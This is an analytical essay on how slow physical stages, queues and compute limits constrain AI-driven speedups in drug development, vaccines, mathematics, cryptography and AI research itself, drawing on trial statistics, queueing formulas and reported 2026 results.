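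Each mixture was meant to react for 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had reacted together, six rounds would have taken five days, but the project took six months, so the reactions account for only about 3% of the time. Some of the remaining time was due to limited capacity, since the robots had to process up to 146 plates in a round, and some plates sat for longer than 20 hours when the laboratory was busy. Staff also had to fix problems that GPT-5 could not fix alone. Some ingredients formed solids that prevented accurate measurement, so staff tested new versions by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.

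OpenAI says that once GPT-5 had a computer, web access and the relevant papers, including the one that described the previous record, it took three rounds and two months to set the record. The staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the jump in performance that followed was not all due to GPT-5.

With enough robots and ingredients ready in advance, a laboratory might cut the project's six rounds to a couple of weeks without making any reaction faster. If each round required growing mice for six months, the project would take three years even in a perfect laboratory.

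### Waiting for patients

Deep Phenotype split clinical development in a similar way. It started from the benchmark by Paul's team of 108 months from choosing a candidate drug to launching it.

| Part | Months | Share that AI might remove |
|---|---|---|
| Treating and following patients | 54 | none |
| Setting up and running the trials | 26 | 40–60% |
| Regulatory review | 16 | none |
| Work before human trials | 12 | 10–25% |

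The savings come to 12–19 months, or 11–17% of the total. These figures rest on Deep Phenotype's own assumptions, some of which are cautious. Recruitment overlaps with treatment, because doctors are already following the first patients while they look for the last ones, and Deep Phenotype counted all of that overlap as treatment. If treatment and follow-up take 40% of the total time rather than 50%, AI could remove 15–23%. With the 50% share, development would be only twice as fast even if everything else took no time.

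The 54 months are not all fixed by biology either. Many trials end when a certain number of patients have relapsed or died, and a larger trial reaches that number sooner. For a trial that gives half its patients the drug, a standard formula is

relapses needed ≈ 31 / (ln *h*)²

where *h* is the relapse rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The next table assumes that all the patients start on the same day and that, in the trial as a whole, 10% of those still well relapse each year.

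| Effect of the drug | Relapses needed | Patients | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts relapses by a quarter | 380 | 1,000 | 4.5 years |
| Cuts relapses by a quarter | 380 | 4,000 | 11 months |
| Cuts relapses by half | 65 | 1,000 | 8 months |

Enrolling four times as many patients would cut the wait by more than three years, if researchers can recruit them. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which average recruitment time rose from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to about 18 months in 2016–2019. An 11-month trial also can't show whether the drug still works in the third year. And if a drug for a slow disease has no effect until the second year of treatment, adding patients won't reveal the effect any sooner.

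A better drug saves as much time as a bigger trial, and needs no extra patients.

### Can intelligence work around slow experiments?

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), accepts most of this. Processes in cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and some experiments have to follow others, so a large project takes a minimum amount of time however clever the people or machines working on it. He is "very skeptical" that AI could produce 100 years of biological progress in one year, but he thinks it could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

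Slow experiments are often not what delays the most important discoveries. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or change living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Biologists knew about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel.

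CRISPR is a good example of a long delay that better thinking might have shortened, though the missed idea is easier to see now that CRISPR is a well-known success. Regulators first approved a CRISPR medicine in late 2023, 11 years after researchers published the editing method. An earlier idea would have started those 11 years sooner without shortening them.

Amodei also expects AI to change the experiments themselves. Choosing them better would mean running fewer. Ryu reports that the company Exscientia reached a drug candidate in 12 to 15 months, compared with an industry average of 4.5 years, by making 150 to 250 compounds instead of 500 to 1,200. New methods might let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and simulation might replace some experiments. The best simulation programs already predict how tightly similar molecules bind to a well-known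 protein with a typical error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, roughly a fivefold error in binding strength. That is accurate enough for researchers to skip some measurements, but these programs can't predict what a molecule will do in a cell or an animal.

Finally, Amodei blames much of the length of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, and the relapse table supports this. His example is the mRNA COVID vaccines, which were approved in nine months. They worked very well, but the disease was also spreading fast, so enough volunteers caught it within a few months to show the difference between the vaccine and the placebo. A vaccine against a rare or slow disease would have taken longer to test even if it worked just as well.

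Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how common such quick trials become. He expects that a good drug could get from start to finish in about a year and that a disease might need "a few tries". His 5 to 10 years would fit five to ten attempts in a row at a year each, but at most one at the 8 years that trials and review take in Paul's benchmark.

Koller is less optimistic about the pace. Her essay "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", as summarised in insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, argues that scientists don't understand diseases well enough, so AI may design better drugs for the wrong targets. Shaywitz connects this to speed, noting that AI improves quickly at tasks such as programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds, but the final check on a drug is whether patients get better. More computing power can't make a brain disease progress faster so that researchers learn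 sooner whether a treatment worked.

Testing in mice is faster, but it is often a poor check. Deep Phenotype cites a study in which the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduced only about 30% of the protein changes seen in people.

Koller and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Deep Phenotype says that better signs of whether a drug is working could shorten the time doctors have to follow patients, and Amodei says much the same about drugs against ageing, whose full effects take decades to appear. They disagree mainly about how soon anyone could find such signs and prove them reliable.

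### Early signs that stand in for the final outcome

A surrogate endpoint is an early sign that a trial measures in place of the outcome patients care about. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, for example, and the amount of HIV in the blood as a surrogate for illness and death from AIDS. If a surrogate is good, a trial can end in months rather than years.

A sign can predict who gets ill without being a good surrogate. Heart attack survivors with more frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so suppressing those beats seemed likely to save lives. In the late 1980s a trial called CAST tested drugs that do this. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who did not. Verubecestat likewise lowered amyloid-β without helping patients.

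Researchers therefore have to show that *changing* the sign changes the outcome. They compare completed trials and check whether

drug's effect on the outcome ≈ *a* + *b* × drug's effect on the early sign

where *a* and *b* are the same for every trial. If the trials fit the line closely, a new drug's effect on the sign is a good guide to its effect on patients. Each trial gives only one point on the line, even if it had thousands of patients, and it gives that point only after the final outcome is known. If the outcome takes five years to appear and the sign takes six months, researchers need several five-year trials before they can trust a six-month one. After that, each new trial could save four and a half years.

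The same problem appears even when the slow test takes only a day. Smith and colleagues screened their mixtures in tiny wells, then retested the best ones in larger tubes, which let in more oxygen. Of the six best mixtures in the paper, the one that made the cheapest protein in the tubes made the least protein in the wells. Both tests were quick, so they soon found the mismatch, but a company that chooses Alzheimer's drugs with a blood test could wait years to discover a similar one.

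Shaywitz, who worked on early signs of this kind at Merck, recalls that a company wanted a lot of evidence before it would stop a drug project because of one. Regulators want even more before they let a trial end early. The FDA sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, usually on condition that the company completes another trial. Patients get the drug sooner, but finding out whether it helps them takes just as long.

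AI could help most by searching data from finished trials. Some companies and hospitals have kept blood samples and scans from patients whose outcomes they now know. If an AI system found a new sign in the old scans, researchers could check it against those outcomes in a few weeks, without having to wait for the outcomes to occur. They would still need to be careful with a drug that works in a new way, because CAST showed that a drug can improve the sign and harm the patient by another route.

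## Where does the bottleneck go when one stage speeds up?

When a laboratory is short of capacity, candidates have to queue before their own tests can begin, and speeding up an earlier stage can lengthen the queue. A project may then take longer than it did before the improvement.

### How a queue grows

In 1961 John Little, an American operations researcher, proved a rule that holds for almost any queue:

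items in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

If a laboratory receives 9.5 candidates a month and usually has 19 on hand, Little's law gives an average stay of two months, so the manager doesn't need to time individual candidates to work it out.

To predict how long the stay will be, the simplest formula is

average time in the stage = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Suppose a laboratory can test 10 candidates a month, one after another, so each test takes about three days on average. Utilisation is the share of the laboratory's capacity in use.

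| Arrivals per month | Utilisation | Average time in the laboratory | Candidates on hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | half a month | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |

Candidates wait even when the laboratory has spare capacity, because they arrive unevenly and some tests take longer than others. Staff can't use a quiet week to test candidates that haven't arrived yet. The busier the laboratory is, the longer it takes to clear a backlog after a bad month. It never catches up if more than 10 candidates arrive a month. At 12 a month, the backlog grows by 2 a month, and after five years a new candidate joins a queue of 120 and waits a year.

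Suppose designing a candidate used to take three months, and the designers sent 8 candidates a month to a laboratory that could test 10. Each candidate spent another half month at the laboratory, for a total of 3.5 months. With an AI tool, a design takes one day and the designers send 9.9 candidates a month. The total rises to about ten months because candidates wait longer for testing, and the laboratory finishes only about two more a month. If the designers instead use the tool to compare many designs and still send only the best 8, the total falls to about half a month. If they keep sending 9.9, raising the laboratory's capacity from 10 to 11 tests a month cuts each candidate's time there from ten months to less than one.

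Little's law requires only stable long-run averages, but the waiting formula also assumes that candidates arrive at random, that test times vary a lot, that the laboratory does one test at a time and that no candidate leaves the queue untested. In practice, managers stop sending samples when the shelves are full. A laboratory that starts with no backlog would also need years to get close to the two-month average and decades to get close to ten months, so the bottom rows show long-run averages rather than what to expect next year.

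The British mathematician John Kingman published a more general approximation, also in 1961, that adds variability:

wait before the test ≈ (*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)) × ((*a*² + *b*²) / 2) × average test time

Here *ρ* (rho) is utilisation, *a* measures how unevenly candidates arrive and *b* how much test times vary, each as a standard deviation divided by its average. When *a* and *b* both equal 1, this reduces to the simple formula, and the wait at 95% utilisation is 1.9 months. If both fall to 0.5, the wait drops to about two weeks. If candidates arrive in bursts, so that *a* rises to 2 while *b* stays at 1, it grows to almost five months. An AI tool that delivers a hundred designs at once can therefore lengthen the wait even if the yearly total stays the same.

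### Evidence from product development

Most evidence about queues in development comes from engineering companies. In *From Project to Process Management*, Adler, Mandelbaum and colleagues (1995) pointed out that planning tools usually treat each project as independent, although projects in the same organisation compete for the same people and equipment. They modelled engineers and equipment as workstations, and projects as jobs that are either being worked on or waiting.

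A year later, in *Getting the Most out of Your Product Development Process*, Adler, Mandelbaum and colleagues (1996) advised managers to take on fewer projects at once, add capacity at the bottlenecks and even out the workload, as the formulas suggest. Manufacturers that did this had cut development time by 30–50%. But they had also introduced standard templates and trained staff to work across departments, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the reduction came from shorter queues.

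Overload can also reduce capacity. In *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, Repenning (2001) studied how this happens. When engineers find problems late in a project, managers move people from the next project to fix them. The next project then gets less early work, so it has more late problems, and the cycle repeats. In *Past the Tipping Point*, Repenning and two colleagues argued that a temporary increase in workload can push an organisation into this cycle permanently. In the simple queue, by contrast, the backlog clears once arrivals fall. Their argument relies on simulations informed by fieldwork, so it is better evidence of how the cycle could work than of how many companies are in it.

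Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management writer, popularized the rule that the slowest stage should set the pace for the whole chain in the 1984 novel *The Goal*. Under this rule, managers keep a small stock of work in front of the slowest stage so that it is never idle, and release new work only as fast as that stage can process it. When they later raise its capacity, they have to look for the new bottleneck.

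Suppose a team can design 8 candidates a month, test 10 and scale up 12, and none of them fail. Making design 100 times faster raises output from 8 to just 10 a month, because testing becomes the bottleneck. Doubling testing capacity then raises output to 12, because scale-up becomes the bottleneck.

Goldratt wrote about factories, where parts are interchangeable, so making extras is pointless. Drug candidates differ, so extra designs can be useful even if the laboratory can't test them all. In research, limiting the number of candidates that enter testing makes more sense than limiting the number of ideas.

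### When one cause of failure gives way to others

In drug research, a bottleneck can also move from one cause of failure to another. Ismail Kola and John Landis examined why drugs failed in human trials in *Can the pharmaceutical industry reduce attrition rates?* (2004). In 1991, about 40% of failures happened because the body absorbed the drug poorly or broke it down the wrong way. By 2000, the share was below 10%. Companies had learned to check for these problems early, for instance by mixing compounds with liver enzymes in a dish, and dropped bad compounds before any patient took them. By 2000, lack of benefit and lack of safety each accounted for about 30% of failures.

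Shares add up to 100%, so the other causes' shares of failures would have grown even if those causes had become no more common. The number of successes is more informative. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials and 90 fail, 36 because of absorption or metabolism. If better tests prevented those 36 failures, and the rescued drugs then succeeded as often as the other 64, about six more drugs would succeed. The success rate would rise from 10% to almost 16%.

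The chance that a drug entering trials would reach approval fell from about 10% in 2014 to closer to 8% in 2020, according to *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, a 2026 essay on AI and drug development. Many of the rescued drugs probably failed later because they didn't work. Companies also moved to harder diseases, which could have hidden a real gain.

The 40% may also have been a special case. In 1997 Tony Kennedy re-examined an older set of British drug failures, 39% of which had the same cause. Without the drugs for infections, the figure was 7%. Part of the improvement in the 1990s could therefore have come from companies testing different kinds of drugs.

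### Twenty-three thousand drugs

The number of drugs in development has since grown greatly. Citeline's *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026* (2026) counted 22,940 worldwide at the start of 2026, including those still in laboratory and animal tests. According to Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* (2026), the number of candidates roughly doubled over the past decade while approvals stayed at about 50 a year. Formation Bio, a drug developer, has an interest in this argument because its strategy depends on trials being the bottleneck.

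By Little's law, a drug pipeline can double in size if twice as many drugs enter each year or each one stays twice as long. Trials have become longer, but IQVIA's median of 10 years in 2025 is not far above the 9.1 years that Schuhmacher's team cited for projects around 2010, so most of the growth must come from more drugs entering. If approvals haven't risen, the extra drugs have either failed or are still in development.

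Many of the extra drugs in the pipeline could be too new to have reached approval. A drug approved in 2025 typically entered human trials around 2015, when the pipeline was much smaller. If the extra drugs are as good as the old ones, approvals should start to climb by the early 2030s.

The comparison is also imperfect because the 50 approvals are the FDA's, while the pipeline covers the whole world. Citeline reports that China has overtaken the United States in bringing new drugs to market, so some drugs that seem to be missing may be on sale there. The pipeline count isn't exact either, since Citeline attributes a small fall in the latest total to a clean-up of its data. And approvals did rise earlier, from about 25 a year in the early 2000s. The flat decade is therefore weak evidence of a queue, though it suggests that a shortage of candidates wasn't what held approvals back. The long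 decline that Scannell called Eroom's law suggests the same.

### A hundred drugs for the same target

Bruce Booth, who invests in young biotech companies, expects AI to make the problem worse before it gets better, according to Pearlman's summary of an essay Booth published in October 2026. AI lets small teams design molecules that used to require a large company, but the models work best on targets and types of molecule that researchers already know, so many of the resulting drugs are similar. Booth counts more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular targets, and at least 30 targets with more than 30 programmes each. Over the next three to five years, he expects these drugs to compete for animal safety studies, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and many of them to lose to existing treatments.

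The essay draws a parallel with a 2001 report in which Lehman Brothers and McKinsey warned that the human genome would give companies more targets than they could handle. Its subtitle, according to Osborne in BioWorld, was "Drug Pipelines Face Indigestion Until The New Biology Ripens". Genomics produced new, untested targets, and drugs for them often failed. AI is instead producing more drugs for old targets. These drugs should fail less often in Phase 2, but the tenth success against a target is worth much less than the first.

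Other counts show drugs crowding onto the same targets. Formation Bio reports that the typical number of drugs per target rose from two or three to seven or eight over two decades. *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* lists at least 34 drugs, approved or in trials, against PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, and more than 300 clinical programmes against CD19, a protein on certain immune cells. Shaywitz cites Koller's finding that the number of new targets entering the pipeline each year fell sharply during the decade when the pipeline nearly doubled.

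AI can't have caused most of this. Koller's figures end in 2024, when AI-designed drugs were still a tiny part of the pipeline, and researchers have known about PCSK9 since 2003. A simpler explanation is that investors prefer targets that already work. PharmaTimes' *Fortune favours the brave* (2026) calls this "target herding" and links it to a falling appetite for risk. Companies also imitate successful drugs, such as the new obesity drugs. AI could still add to the crowding, because a company already taking a risk on a new technology has a good reason not to take another on an unproven target.

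It is less certain whether the crowding has made queues longer. According to Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News, many late-stage trials moved during the recent boom to the United States, where the supply of trial sites, trained staff and manufacturing capacity could not grow quickly, and "costs exploded". A shortage can raise prices instead of lengthening waits, since a rich company can pay to go first. But the IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials, which include some of the most crowded targets, were enrolling patients faster than before, which would be surprising if companies were already competing for patients on a large scale.

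As Booth accepts, patients may also benefit from having many similar drugs, because the best of thirty is probably better than the first, and competition can lower prices. Investors are more likely to lose money.

Companies could shorten any queue by sending only their best candidates to trials, but it takes years to find out whether they choose well. Formation Bio gives the example of a company that succeeds in three of its first five Phase 2 trials, when the industry average is about 30%. A company with only average skill would do at least that well 16% of the time. To bring that chance below the usual 5% threshold, the company would need six successes in ten trials. Each Phase 2 trial takes two to four years, so a small company may run out of money before it has enough results.

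### How the COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months

The COVID-19 vaccines show that a series of slow stages can become much shorter without a breakthrough in any one stage. The fastest earlier vaccine, developed against mumps in the 1960s, took about four years. Moderna's took 11 months from design to emergency use, and nine of those months came after the first human dose.

| Step for Moderna's vaccine | Date | Time since the previous step |
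|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | |
| Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the design | 13 January 2020 | 2 days |
| First human dose | 16 March 2020 | 9 weeks |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July 2020 | 19 weeks |
| First result on protection | 16 November 2020 | 16 weeks |
| FDA allows emergency use | 18 December 2020 | about 5 weeks |

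Design took only two days, less than 1% of the total, because scientists had already spent years learning how to deliver messenger RNA into cells. They also knew from research on MERS, a related virus, how to hold the spike protein in the right shape.

Most of the later time savings came from overlapping stages. Moderna began Phase 2 before Phase 1 had finished, and animal studies continued while volunteers were already receiving the vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech tested four versions side by side, then combined Phases 2 and 3 in a single trial. British and European regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Manufacturers built production lines and made doses during the trials, so most of the scale-up added no time to the overall schedule.

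Companies rarely gamble their own money on making doses before they know whether a vaccine works. Suppose production costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 30% chance of working. A company that waits for the result pays only if the vaccine works, so its expected cost is $300 million. Starting early costs the full $1 billion, which is $700 million more on average. Because the company gains from starting early only 30% of the time, launching a successful vaccine sooner must be worth more than $2.3 billion to justify the extra cost. Few ordinary drugs would earn that much more by launching six months earlier. In a pandemic that was costing the world trillions of dollars, it was an easy decision for a government.

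Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme, committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Moderna received public money for both development and manufacturing. Pfizer paid for its own development, but the government agreed to buy $1.95 billion worth of its vaccine if it was authorised and Pfizer delivered it.

Some stages did not get shorter. Moderna's two doses had to be four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after the last dose. Meeting those two requirements alone took about three months, more than a quarter of the total. Researchers also had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease, but that wait was short because the virus was spreading fast. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people, and its first analysis was based on 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group.

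Speed also had drawbacks. Merck abandoned both its vaccines in January 2021. Sanofi and GSK, which had a US agreement worth up to $2.1 billion, had to reformulate theirs after a weak immune response in older people. A Baltimore factory making two companies' vaccines at once contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's. The trials couldn't show how long protection would last, and after the authorisations many volunteers in the placebo groups took the vaccine, which made later comparisons harder.

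To make room for COVID-19 vaccines, the manufacturer Catalent had to cancel production slots for Tepezza, a drug for a thyroid disease that can damage eyesight, and patients faced a shortage for several months. Governments could prioritize a few vaccines at every stage, but they couldn't do the same for all 23,000 drugs in development.

As soon as regulators authorised the vaccines, the bottleneck moved again, this time to the supply of doses. By late spring 2021 the United States had more than enough, and clinics were looking for people willing to take them, while many poorer countries were still waiting for deliveries.

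## What happens in research that needs no physical experiment?

In some research, people can produce, check and use a result entirely on computers. Such work can speed up as much as the computers allow, but if any of those steps stays slow, Amdahl's law again limits the gain. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore expect "highly jagged" progress, with fields whose results a computer can check moving ahead of the others.

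A fast check matters because it reduces the time lost on each failed attempt. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%. If an attempt and its check together take a minute, one computer can finish all 3,000 in about two days. If each attempt takes 35 days, as a round of drug chemistry does in Ryu's example, doing them one after another would take 288 years.

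### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and every step of its proof unambiguously in a language such as Lean. A small program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The check usually takes seconds or minutes.

People can take years to check a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. A panel of 12 referees spent years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so a computer could check it, finishing in 2014. The checker was fast even then, but writing the formal proof was slow. AI systems can now do much of that writing.

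A proof checker has almost exactly 1 for what Scannell and Bosley, writing about drug tests, call predictive validity. A thousand wrong proofs do no harm, because the checker rejects them all. AI systems can also learn from the checker's results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed.

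A person still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because a proof checker can't verify that it means what mathematicians intended. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow can ever break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the computer-checked proof. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

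If every agent worked for all 88 hours, together they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. A creep laboratory can't finish a century-long test in 88 hours by hanging up more metal bars. But the 88 hours may not include all the work behind the idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

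A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model made at least partial progress on about 9% of them. Drug projects fail about as often, but a failed proof uses only computing time.

The Xena Project (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker. That left about 400 for people to check, which would take one expert about eight years at a week each. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers catch automatically. Without formal proofs, faster mathematics would soon create a backlog of proofs to check, like the backlog from faster drug design.

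In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026, about 16 times the previous record pace of four in a year. This measures throughput on famous problems, which may not be the most useful ones. The pace also can't last, since it would exhaust the other 68 in about 13 months. Still, nothing in drug or materials development has sped up nearly as much.

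The main remaining physical limit is the supply of computers, and the cost of using them is falling. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If it keeps falling fourfold a year, a search that costs $1 million today will cost about $1,000 in five years.

Other mathematicians can use a new theorem the day it appears, but engineers who want to build something with it still have to test and qualify what they build.

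### An attack in 60 hours

Cryptography is partly mathematics, and AI has sped it up in a similar way. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

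Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving the strength of a 128-bit system therefore cuts the work by far more than half, from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

Two years is almost 300 times as long as 60 hours, but the reviewers weren't working on HAWK full time. The comparison also applies only to finding attacks. Researchers can check an attack quickly, often by running it on a smaller version of the system. They usually can't prove that no attack exists, so their trust in a system comes partly from years of failed attempts to break it. AI could make many more attempts in the same time, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

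According to PostQuantum.com (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. That was easy because nobody was using it yet. Replacing a method already in use takes much longer. In 2005 researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for making digital fingerprints of files. In 2017 another team used such a weakness to make two different files with the same fingerprint. In 2022 the US standards agency asked users to stop relying on SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after the 2005 discovery.

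The delay comes from replacing everything that has the old method built in. Two devices can switch to the new method only if both support it, and some card readers and industrial controllers have to be replaced by hand. If review takes two years and replacement takes 25, cutting the review to 60 hours makes the whole process only 1.08 times as fast. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the replacement, so faster discovery can make users less safe until they switch.

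### AI systems that do AI research

AI research looks almost as digital as mathematics. Researchers write code, train models and test them, all on computers, and a company can use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined research tasks that staff gave the company's agents and that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of these tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

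If the completed tasks had taken no time and the rest as long as before, this kind of work would have gone about 1.85 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because the 46% of tasks that were completed may account for a different share of the time, and people also have to check the agents' work. The measurement also excluded projects that take months.

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't fully check the work because Anthropic redacted most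 of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A twofold gain is much smaller than the increase in code. Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The two figures cover different periods, and extra lines aren't always useful, but the gap suggests that writing code was only part of what limited progress.

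### Is computing power the weak link?

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea improves it, and training takes computing power ("compute"). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If AI supplies far more researchers but no more chips, most of their ideas may have to wait for compute before they can be tested.

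How much a fixed supply of compute limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Suppose compute has a weight of 45% in research. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress only 2.2 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.1, the limit would be about 1.1 times, and with an elasticity of one or more, there would be no limit.

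Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method looks at how each company changed its mix of staff and compute as the prices changed. The companies spent a growing share on compute, which can mean two opposite things:

| What researchers need besides labour | Its price compared with wages | Estimated elasticity |
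|---|---|---|
| Any computing power | Fell | 2.58 |
| Experiments nearly as large as the best models | Rose | −0.10 |

If experiments can use any compute, the companies bought more compute as it got cheaper and used it in place of labour. If experiments have to keep up with the size of the best models, each experiment became more expensive, and the companies kept paying because they needed it. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help at all without more experiments.

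The data can't settle which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the wages come from job adverts. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, so the second estimate largely depends on it. They warn that the assumption "could be badly wrong".

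The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a model can predict the behavior of one a thousand times larger, a laboratory can run a thousand small tests with the resources one full-size test would take. Chan and colleagues point out that some predictions from very small models already work, and that more research could improve them.

Researchers who test an idea on a small model are using it as a surrogate endpoint for a large one, and it can mislead them as surrogate endpoints do in clinical trials. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement in AI software may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, which tests on small models would underrate. Cunningham's group cites one estimate that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at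 the largest scale.

Economists who study the question often leave it open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others, calls Whitfill and Wu's earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measuring their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

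The same question affects how people read METR's result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them. Counting that extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

pace of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

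In this formula the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is exactly one, so limited compute slows progress without capping it. Doubling labour alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.46. To double the pace with labour alone, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic's technical staff have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it "very unlikely" that AI helps as much as it would if everyone did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

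### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no extra people or chips. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where one point is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

In the historical data, training efficiency and research effort each grew about threefold a year. To keep the pace steady, a rise in efficiency therefore has to bring an equal proportional rise in research effort. Making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

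Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025. If AI made staff four times as productive over that range, each point raised productivity by about 9%. If it made them only twice as productive, each point raised it by about 4%. A gain of 15% a point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain itself, although Cunningham's group thinks it is getting stronger.

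Chan and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, consider what could happen after full automation. If the returns to research match those in past data and there are no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. But a large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't shorten it. Companies could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or make training more efficient, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

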